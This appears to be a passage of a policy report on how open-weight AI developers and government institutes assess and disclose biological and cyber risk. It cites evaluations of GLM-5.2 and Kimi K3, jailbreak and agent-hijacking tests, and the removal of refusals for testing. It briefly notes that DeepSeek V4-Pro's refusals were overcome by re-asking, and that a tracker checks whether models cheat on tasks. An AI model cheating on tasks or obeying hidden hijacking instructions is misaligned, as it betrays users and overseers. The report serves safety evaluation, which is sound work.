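RAND's review is better evidence on more recent practice because it extends to April 2026 and covers nearly four times as many entries. It suggests that reporting remained scarce, but it is not a fully independent check because Stephen Casper is an author of both papers.

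CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some benchmarks missing from the company's own report, so a reader who relied on DeepSeek's selection would have formed too favourable a view of the model. This does not establish that DeepSeek saw poor results and hid them, because developers choose a limited number of benchmarks for each release, often to advertise what the model does well.

Z.ai's public position has changed since the GLM-4.5 report. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which it produced with the consultancy Concordia AI, treats evaluating a model's worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that worst-case assessment of open models requires analysing their potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. A safeguards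 test of the released version is hardly sufficient under this standard. Whether a developer meets the standard has to be judged from the documents that accompany each model.

### What a useful disclosure contains

An outsider could begin to assess a release's biological and cyber risk from five facts: the result of a biology test, the result of a cyber test, what happened to those results after someone removed the safeguards or retrained the model, who outside the company examined the work, and whether all of this took place before the weights went public. OpenAI published all five for gpt-oss. Anyone can check whether a developer has published these facts, although producing some of them takes a specialist.

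The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows how much a developer of closed models can disclose. Its entry for tests under Anthropic's safety levels lists work on virology, evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and practical laboratory skills. For a higher level of danger, it lists tests of whether a model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research. It names outside organisations in connection with these tests, including SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and the AI company Faculty. According to the entry, Anthropic also described its testing set-up, the use of model versions without refusals, human comparison scores and the thresholds for interpreting results. The supporting passage in the system card is 12 pages long.

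Anthropic is well staffed and evidently still uses outside tests. A smaller developer need not be embarrassed to do the same, and could name its testers in its model card. This takes almost no effort and gives readers someone to ask about the work.

Readers learn much less from an assessor's name without a description of what the assessor did. For example, METR reviewed the method OpenAI used to evaluate a tampered model in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, two of the three categories of danger that OpenAI tracks. METR did not attempt to fully assess the model's abilities. Someone who saw only its name in a list of reviewers might easily assume it had given an endorsement when it had not.

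The card should also identify the version that the developer tested, because developers often document a whole family of models together and its members can differ greatly. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and another has 27 billion, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese trade article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Readers could not infer from a reassuring biology score for the smaller version that the larger one is safe.

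Dates matter because a developer can act on a bad result only while it still controls the weights. Some developers announce a model, or sell access to it, before they let anyone download it. According to @IT, RedMonk found that this interval has been growing overall. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. In three months, an outside team could run most of the tests in OpenAI's study if the developer gave it the weights privately.

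However, a delay is not evidence that such testing took place. RedMonk thinks the reasons for waiting have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgment. A company may want to sell access for a while before competitors can host its model. Only a dated account of the tests would show whether the company used the delay for safety review.

### What silence can mean

When a developer publishes no domain risk assessment, the simplest explanation is that it did not make one. Casper and colleagues offer two other explanations for the gaps in their table: developers may do the work without documenting it, or the methods may be too immature to use. Immature methods may partly explain missing evaluations of tampered models, since there is no standard procedure and a test that covers one kind of retraining can miss another. They are a much weaker explanation for missing results on ordinary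 biology and cyber questions, which developers can run on a model with existing tools.

A developer might also keep a test private because the results are hazardous. A detailed account of which steps towards a pathogen a model handles well could help someone decide what to ask it. This hazard can justify withholding questions, answers and perhaps a breakdown by task, but it is a poor reason to conceal that a test took place or who conducted it. OpenAI kept its most sensitive questions private and still published the scores, the number of scientists who took the tests and the names of its reviewers.

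Information missing from a model card may also have been published elsewhere. Most of what is known about the dangers of gpt-oss comes from a paper separate from its card. Casper and colleagues found that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had published companion models, such as Qwen3Guard, that screen requests and answers for harmful content. These do not change what the main model can do, and an attacker who downloads it can run it without them, but they are still safety work that a search of the main model's card could miss.

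Outsiders also publish results. The AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, which includes models from Z.ai and Moonshot, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Independent results are valuable because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Much of the tracker covers other problems, though, such as whether a model cheats on its tasks or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Its results also show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but this finding concerns refusals, which matter little once a model's weights are public.

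A developer that has tested its model and found it harmless has an obvious reason to publish the result, which would answer critics and reassure customers. If such developers usually publish, those that publish nothing are more likely to have run no test or to have disliked what they found. This reasoning is weaker where publishing could harm the developer, as may be the case for the internal testing at DeepSeek that an unnamed source described to the South China Morning Post. An unfavourable result might attract regulators at home or sanctions abroad, and even a favourable one would raise questions about the method.

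When a developer publishes nothing about a model's biological or cyber risk, outsiders can reasonably treat that risk as unassessed for practical purposes, because they cannot rely on a test they don't know about. They cannot conclude that the developer was negligent, since it may have tested the model without publishing the results. A developer that hasn't tested may need outside specialists, while one that tested privately may only need to add a page to its next model card.

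Comparisons with closed models need the same care. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends reporting access conditions, measured behaviour, documentation and transparency separately, and acknowledging that some developers disclose more than others. The length of a system card does not show how dangerous a model is. Open weights also let other researchers repeat a test on a fixed version of a model and check each other's results, an advantage that documents do not capture. But they can do this only after the developer has released the model, a decision that the test should have informed.

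### What company frameworks commit developers to

Besides model cards, which describe past releases, some companies publish a general policy on how they will identify, test for and respond to dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies of the twelve companies that had published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

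The policies' scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian company, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Company size explains only part of this. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on whether it has a senior executive dedicated to risk, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati firm G42 each scored 25 per cent, although Microsoft could afford such an executive more easily than Cohere or G42. The median score on this criterion was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

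The best existing practice was also weakest in risk analysis and evaluation, where a developer without specialists most needs an example to copy. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached only 39 per cent in this area, against 75 per cent for governance. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A smaller developer looking for a usable threshold would learn little more from all twelve documents than from the gpt-oss study, where OpenAI withheld its thresholds.

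These ratings measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents. They also acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and that the scoring was partly subjective. The ratings may also be too high for the large companies that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, have weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

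The comparison excludes companies that had no framework to rate, so it probably understates the gap between the best-documented developers and the rest. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on risk assessment whether or not they have a framework, and it puts OpenAI well ahead of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, though part of that gap reflects differences in how much the companies disclose.

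Smaller developers could close some of the gap without hiring a biologist. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company fell furthest behind the combined best practice of all twelve in governance, by 55 percentage points. A company needs no laboratory experience to name the person who can stop a release, to have someone outside the model team check that the promised tests took place, or to keep a public record of changes to its policy. It would still need a specialist to decide which test results should stop a release.

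## What do government institutes provide?

The government institutes CAISI, in the United States, and UK AISI, in Britain, employ some of the specialists that smaller developers lack. If a developer agrees, an institute can test a model before release, while there is still time to act on the result. An institute can also test a model that is already available, without the developer's agreement. The companies known to have agreements with CAISI are all large and American. The Chinese open-weight developers did not request the tests of their models that CAISI has published.

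### Testing by agreement

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

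These agreements give CAISI early access to models, and NIST says developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST also says that experts from other parts of government may take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified settings. This testing is close to what an open-weight developer needs before it publishes its weights.

None of the five companies is obviously short of specialists, although xAI relies heavily on benchmarks. A smaller developer, such as the non-profit Ai2, could presumably ask CAISI for the same test, because the Secretary of Commerce has made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. But NIST's announcement contains no application procedure, criteria for choosing among applicants or promise of a reply. CAISI also has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget,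 according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. With that budget, it could not test every capable open model even if every developer asked.

UK AISI also tests closed models from American companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

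Other public bodies offer developers less direct help. The European Union's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with EU law, but it does this as a regulator, not as a testing service for developers. National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. Guidance on good practice is most useful to developers that already employ someone who can follow it.

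### Why the White House left open weights out

The US government has since created a second route to early testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. The detailed framework is confidential, and neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

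On 4 August officials told developers that they would not run these tests on open-weight models, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The exemption also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says the scheme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. It adds that the government might still review an exempt open model if its capabilities rose sharply.

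One reason for this choice is that closed models lead in hacking ability, so they will usually reach a new level of danger first. Another is that Chinese companies would probably not hand unreleased models to the US government. The Straits Times also reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants to support American open-source AI and thinks a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

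But on technical grounds the exemption is backwards. A test before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one because nobody can recall open weights. For the same reason, waiting for a leap in capabilities is a poor plan. The exemption does not prevent CAISI from testing an open model under a separate agreement or after release, but it removes the most obvious way for a small American developer to ask for help.

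### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what an institute can do without a developer's help. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service, so it did not need Z.ai's consent and Z.ai could not see the questions. It used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. To check its setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores.

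CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but it includes a stock market valuation from 17 July. CAISI must therefore have finished the published version at least 31 days after people could download the model.

CAISI reported scores on two demanding cybersecurity benchmarks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. CTF-Archive consists of hard capture-the-flag puzzles from a university training site.

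| Model | Weights | ExploitBench, per cent | CTF-Archive, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | No score | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI also used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to compare GLM-5.2 with older models that had taken different tests. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties from all its results, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91 per cent chance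 if it were 400 points better.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. Its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which put it about four months behind the closed models. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. An estimate of its hacking ability based on its general scores would therefore have been too low.

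The biology results are far less informative about danger. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so the results show that the model is willing to discuss these topics but not whether it can do so accurately.

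The assessment's closest measure of biology capability comes from general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. A biosecurity specialist could learn little from these scores, because the test covers three sciences, none of its questions specifically concern laboratory troubleshooting, and scores this close to the maximum barely distinguish the models.

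CAISI also did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. This probably had little effect on the cyber results, including the ExploitBench score. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten exploit-development tasks that stated no criminal purpose. The omission matters more in biology, where the model refused some questions. CAISI acknowledges the gap and calls its safeguards results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

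CAISI evidently has the engineers to remove refusals itself, but it did not explain why it reported no tests with refusals removed. It may have lacked time, or it may have run such tests and kept the results private.

### What Z.ai had not reported

For each topic, CAISI listed its own findings alongside any the developer had published. Z.ai had reported results for coding but none for cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security. Agent security concerns whether an attacker can take control of a model by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email.

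CAISI's agent-security tests of GLM-5.2 show why outsiders should be careful about how they interpret gaps in a developer's reporting. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model, and none worked. Under automated attacks tailored to the model, it held out longer than the other open models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai reported no such result, either because it had not run the test or because it did not think the result worth publishing, so it was not hiding bad news. The same may be true of its silence on biology. Outsiders cannot check this, although the non-profit SaferAI has separately tested the model.

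### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

The assessment of Kimi K3 was better timed. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July. It covered only cybersecurity, and the institutes called it preliminary. They ran a limited selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and did not say how they got access or whether Moonshot cooperated.

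On ExploitBench, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark is three points higher here than in CAISI's own assessment. The difference is larger than the statistical error CAISI gave, so the set-up probably changed. Small gaps between scores from different publications therefore mean little. Kimi K3's lead of about eight points over GLM-5.2 is more reliable because both scores come from the same assessment.

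The institutes also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave each model ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached 28.5.

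Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models finished it in six or seven out of ten. This difference matters less to a criminal who can leave the model running overnight against an unmonitored network. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

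The range is easier to attack than a real network in several respects. It has no defenders or defensive software, it does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a path through it. A bank's network would be much harder to attack than the range, but a dentist's might not be.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes also warned that their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models, because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

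The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than its strong general scores would imply. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain little about exploits. Kratsios's claim is an allegation and The Decoder's explanation is a hypothesis. Building exploits may simply be harder than answering exam questions. If the hypothesis were right, open models might lag furthest in the fields where closed developers' safeguards are strongest, which could include biology, but this would have to be measured.

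There is no public sign that the assessment affected the release. The institutes did not recommend for or against it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The assessment came four days before the planned release date, so Moonshot could have postponed but could hardly have retrained the model. It may also have thought the results harmless, since they put Kimi K3 well behind models already on sale.

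### How far open models trail

CAISI had been following Chinese open models for some time before these two assessments. In December 2025, 36 days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published results for the model alongside those for three earlier DeepSeek models. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit catalogued software flaws.

| Model | Cybench, per cent | CVE-Bench, per cent |
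|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |

DeepSeek's score on Cybench more than doubled between the original R1 and V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than V3.1 only on the other test, and it still trailed gpt-oss on Cybench. By July 2026 the institutes had moved to harder tests for the leading models, so comparing this table directly with the ExploitBench scores doesn't show how much models have progressed.

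In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tried to estimate how many months leading open models trail closed ones in hacking. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it thought most likely to lead in hacking when they came out. It then looked for closed models that performed about as well and compared release dates. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person without security training, and eight suit an expert with ten years' experience.

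On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as a model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders. UK AISI's headline estimate is that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

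UK AISI puts more weight on the short tasks than on the ranges, because it has fewer ranges and cannot tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long task. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. UK AISI and CAISI used different tests, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6.

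The estimate of four to seven months is a poor guide to the next year. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. Open models might take four months to match them, or much longer. UK AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so the estimate can't be used for biology.

Attacks also cost less with open models. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

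### What a smaller developer can use

For cybersecurity, an institute can supply much of what a developer without specialists cannot make for itself. UK AISI has security experts who build cyber ranges and grade tasks by difficulty, and it can compare a new model with versions of closed models whose safeguards the companies have switched off. A smaller developer could never get those versions. Published results also help developers whose own models no institute has tested. If Ai2 ran the public benchmark ExploitBench and its next Olmo model scored far below GLM-5.2, Ai2 could reasonably argue that releasing Olmo would add little to attackers' ability to build exploits, because they can already download GLM-5.2.

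The developers that most need this help are the least likely to get it. An institute that picks the likely leaders, as UK AISI did, will pass over most open models. This report covers institute assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but none of a Mistral, Xiaomi or Ai2 model. For cyber risk, picking the likely leaders makes sense when an institute has few staff, since the second-best hacking model adds little risk once the best is public. It makes much less sense for biology if the institute ranks models by hacking or general ability. A mid-sized model trained heavily on virology papers could be the most useful open model to a bioweapons maker without ranking near the top of a coding leaderboard.

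Biology is also where the institutes publish least. UK AISI tests models in chemistry and biology, but the summary chart in its trends report shows only the best result so far in each field, not every model's score. CAISI's published results for Kimi K2 Thinking included no test of biological misuse, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI covered only hacking. The institutes may well know how much GLM-5.2 could help with a pathogen. There is a case for keeping a detailed biology report private, because it could point attackers to the best model. But Z.ai's users, and other developers that want to compare their own models, cannot use a private result, and Z.ai can use it only if someone in government passes it on.

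CAISI has recently done more in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the American company Scale AI developed with the institute. Scale ran about 30 models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. They usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Unlike the biology test of GLM-5.2, DualChem measures whether answers are correct. A biology equivalent with scores for named open models would fill the largest gap in the institutes' published work.

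NIST has also launched an evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its value to smaller developers will depend on whether they can submit their own models and whether the selected areas include dangerous capabilities.

An institute also cannot decide whether a model is released. Transformer complains that companies have no obligation to listen to the government testers they admit, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to check its final safeguards. A developer without specialists is poorly placed to argue with an institute about what a result means, but it still has to decide whether a model that reaches, say, step 17 of 32 is too dangerous to publish. The institutes did not offer Moonshot a threshold, and unless the law required otherwise, Moonshot could have ignored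 one.

### The tester's national interest

CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win. NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements with developers. In evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages, and how its downloads compared with those of gpt-oss. A government can reasonably want this information, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether its model could help someone commit a poisoning.

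The scores are still worth taking seriously despite these concerns. GLM-5.2's weights and ExploitBench are both public, so Chinese researchers who doubt the scores can repeat the test. CAISI also reported results favourable to Z.ai, including the failed hijacking attacks. National interest can more easily influence the choice of which models to test, which fields to cover and which findings to publish.

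The US government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

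A smaller American developer might get a private test from CAISI if it asked and CAISI had the staff. To get one, a Chinese developer would have to give its unreleased weights to an arm of a rival government, which few companies in either country would do. UK AISI might be easier to approach, but it is also part of a government with its own security interests, and it ran the Kimi K3 tests jointly with CAISI. Most developers of open-weight models can therefore expect at most a government cybersecurity assessment after release, if their model is good enough to attract attention.

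## What does the Frontier Model Forum offer developers that are not members?

Large AI companies share some of their knowledge of biological and cyber risk through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. The Forum publishes guidance that anyone can read, and runs private channels and expert groups for its members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists best practices, research and information sharing as the Forum's missions, but not testing models for developers.

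### Who belongs

In June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*The AI Security Landscape*). Amazon and Meta were the most recent to join, in May 2024, according to the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page.

The Forum does not exclude companies for publishing weights. Its members OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft all publish weights, and all four signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, also a member, did not sign. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Mistral and Ai2 are not members, and neither are Alibaba, Xiaomi, Nvidia and IBM, which could easily afford to join.

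To join the Frontier Model Forum, a developer must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research, take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

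According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, a model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model can qualify without being the best available. Z.ai would probably meet this capability condition, since CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the closed models in general ability. Z.ai has also published a risk framework, but there is no public sign that it has applied or that the Forum would want it as a member. Ai2 has a non-profit's budget and might fail the capability condition however careful it was.

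The safety conditions require an applicant to already have a process for assessing its models, so a developer without specialists can't join to learn how to set one up.

Members' fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is less than a third of CAISI's budget, so the Forum could hardly test every capable open model even if its members agreed.

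### What a developer can do with the biology guidance

An engineering team without a biologist could start with the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024), which sorts tests by method and subject. The methods are question sets, red-team exercises (in which people probe a model for harmful abilities) and controlled studies like the Hong trial. The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the model's ability to carry out biological work without a person. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six stages, from conceiving a weapon to amplifying the effects of an attack.

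The team could compare its existing tests with this list to find gaps. If it had run only GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it would find that it had covered none of the six stages. An appendix lists 18 public papers, posts and model cards that describe or mention biology tests. The appendix stops in 2024, so the team would have to find newer tests itself.

A developer outside the Forum would next need to decide what result should worry it. The members' thresholds described in the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) differ little. Each depends on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Any developer could copy that wording into its own policy, but it would then have to decide what "significantly" means, which the Forum leaves to each company's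 judgment. The Forum also says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

Even the members use different baselines. In May 2025 OpenAI was comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. An older baseline makes a new model look more helpful, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. The choice matters a great deal for open-weight models, because a baseline that moves with each release hides how small increases add up. The Forum recognises this problem and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

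The Forum says in its thresholds brief that uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, "do not require biosafety experts". That may be true of the participants, but the advice is less helpful than it looks because the Hong trial also needed people who could choose safe stand-ins for dangerous work and judge the results.

A developer with worrying test results could consult the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which describes safeguards and their limitations. Much of it would not work for an open-weight model, including the monitoring and identity checks that work only on a company's own servers. The Forum acknowledges that refusal training may also be less robust for open weights. Methods that limit the knowledge in a model last longer because they change the weights. The Forum discusses four such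 methods and describes three as experimental or only proposed. The fourth is filtering the training data, which a developer has to do before it has a model to test.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest biology publication, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), covers AI agents that operate specialised biology software, such as programs for designing proteins. An agent using this software may be able to do things that neither could do alone, so a developer that tests only its chatbot could miss the danger. The Forum says this concern may be greater for open-weight models, because people can modify them and connect them to other tools. It recommends testing models and tools together but doesn't supply a test, so a developer without a biologist would have no obvious way to complete its assessment.

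No title on the Forum's publications page mentions open-weight models, although four of its members release them. A smaller developer has to work out which advice still applies once the weights are public.

### The three reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends which details of a biological safety evaluation each audience should see. The Forum aims to let readers judge the results without giving would-be attackers useful information or drawing their attention to a weakness.

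| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The question studied, general methods, models tested, an example task, main findings, human scores, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, how testers improved the model's performance |
| 3 | Only those responsible for acting on the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, data used to train it for biology tests, private question sets |

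The developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency may see third-tier material if they need it for a decision. The second tier can include officials, researchers, suppliers and other AI developers. The Forum does not limit this tier to members, but it gives no procedure for outsiders to become trusted.

Suppose a small company wants to compare its open model with a closed one that a Forum member has judged safe enough to release. The member has followed the guidance, so its system card reports that the closed model scored 45 per cent on a private virology test, against 40 per cent for human experts. The small company cannot run that test on its own model because the questions are in the third tier. The second tier covers the details of how the member got the best performance out of its model and its full explanation of why 45 per cent was acceptable. Even if the company's model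 scored 45 per cent on a public test, the two results would not be comparable because the tests differ.

A developer may also publish less about a model that crosses a capability threshold, perhaps little more than an overall risk level. Non-members would then learn the least from tests of the most dangerous models, even though they would most want those results as a warning of what their own next models might do.

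Some experts consulted by the Forum want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. Small open-weight developers will usually want to make this claim, so they could end up publishing more about their own tests than they can find out about other developers' tests.

The Forum's rule for sharing information about flaws suits closed models better than open ones. It allows wider sharing once a company has patched the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. But a flaw in downloaded copies of an open model may be just as useful to an attacker a year later.

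### Guidance on cybersecurity

The Frontier Model Forum offers less on cybersecurity than on biology. Its main cyber publication is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). This technical report on thresholds and safeguards was the first in its series to cover a single field of risk. The Forum's publications page also has a July 2026 brief on testing in several languages for cyber and weapons risks. The page has no cyber equivalent of the biology taxonomy, which includes a ready-made list of tests.

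A later release, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, offers a way to score jailbreaks by what they unlock and how easily people can find and use them. Z.ai could apply the framework to the chatbot on its own servers. It is much less relevant to the published weights, because an attacker can train away the model's refusals without a jailbreak. Non-members can try to influence the framework by submitting public comments until 21 December 2026.

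### What members share with each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that they have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets and advice on how models should handle dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A developer without specialists could use those datasets immediately.

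The Forum said in the same update that it intended to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Its publications page doesn't announce that the trial has begun, but this update is the latest news item there, so the trial may have started without being listed. The wording suggests that the Forum would share with a company like xAI well before Ai2.

Members also meet regularly with biosafety experts from inside and outside their companies. Three of the biology briefs are partly based on these meetings. Non-members can read the briefs' conclusions, but they can't ask the experts how those conclusions apply to a particular model. For a company with no biologist, talking to the experts might be more useful than reading the briefs.

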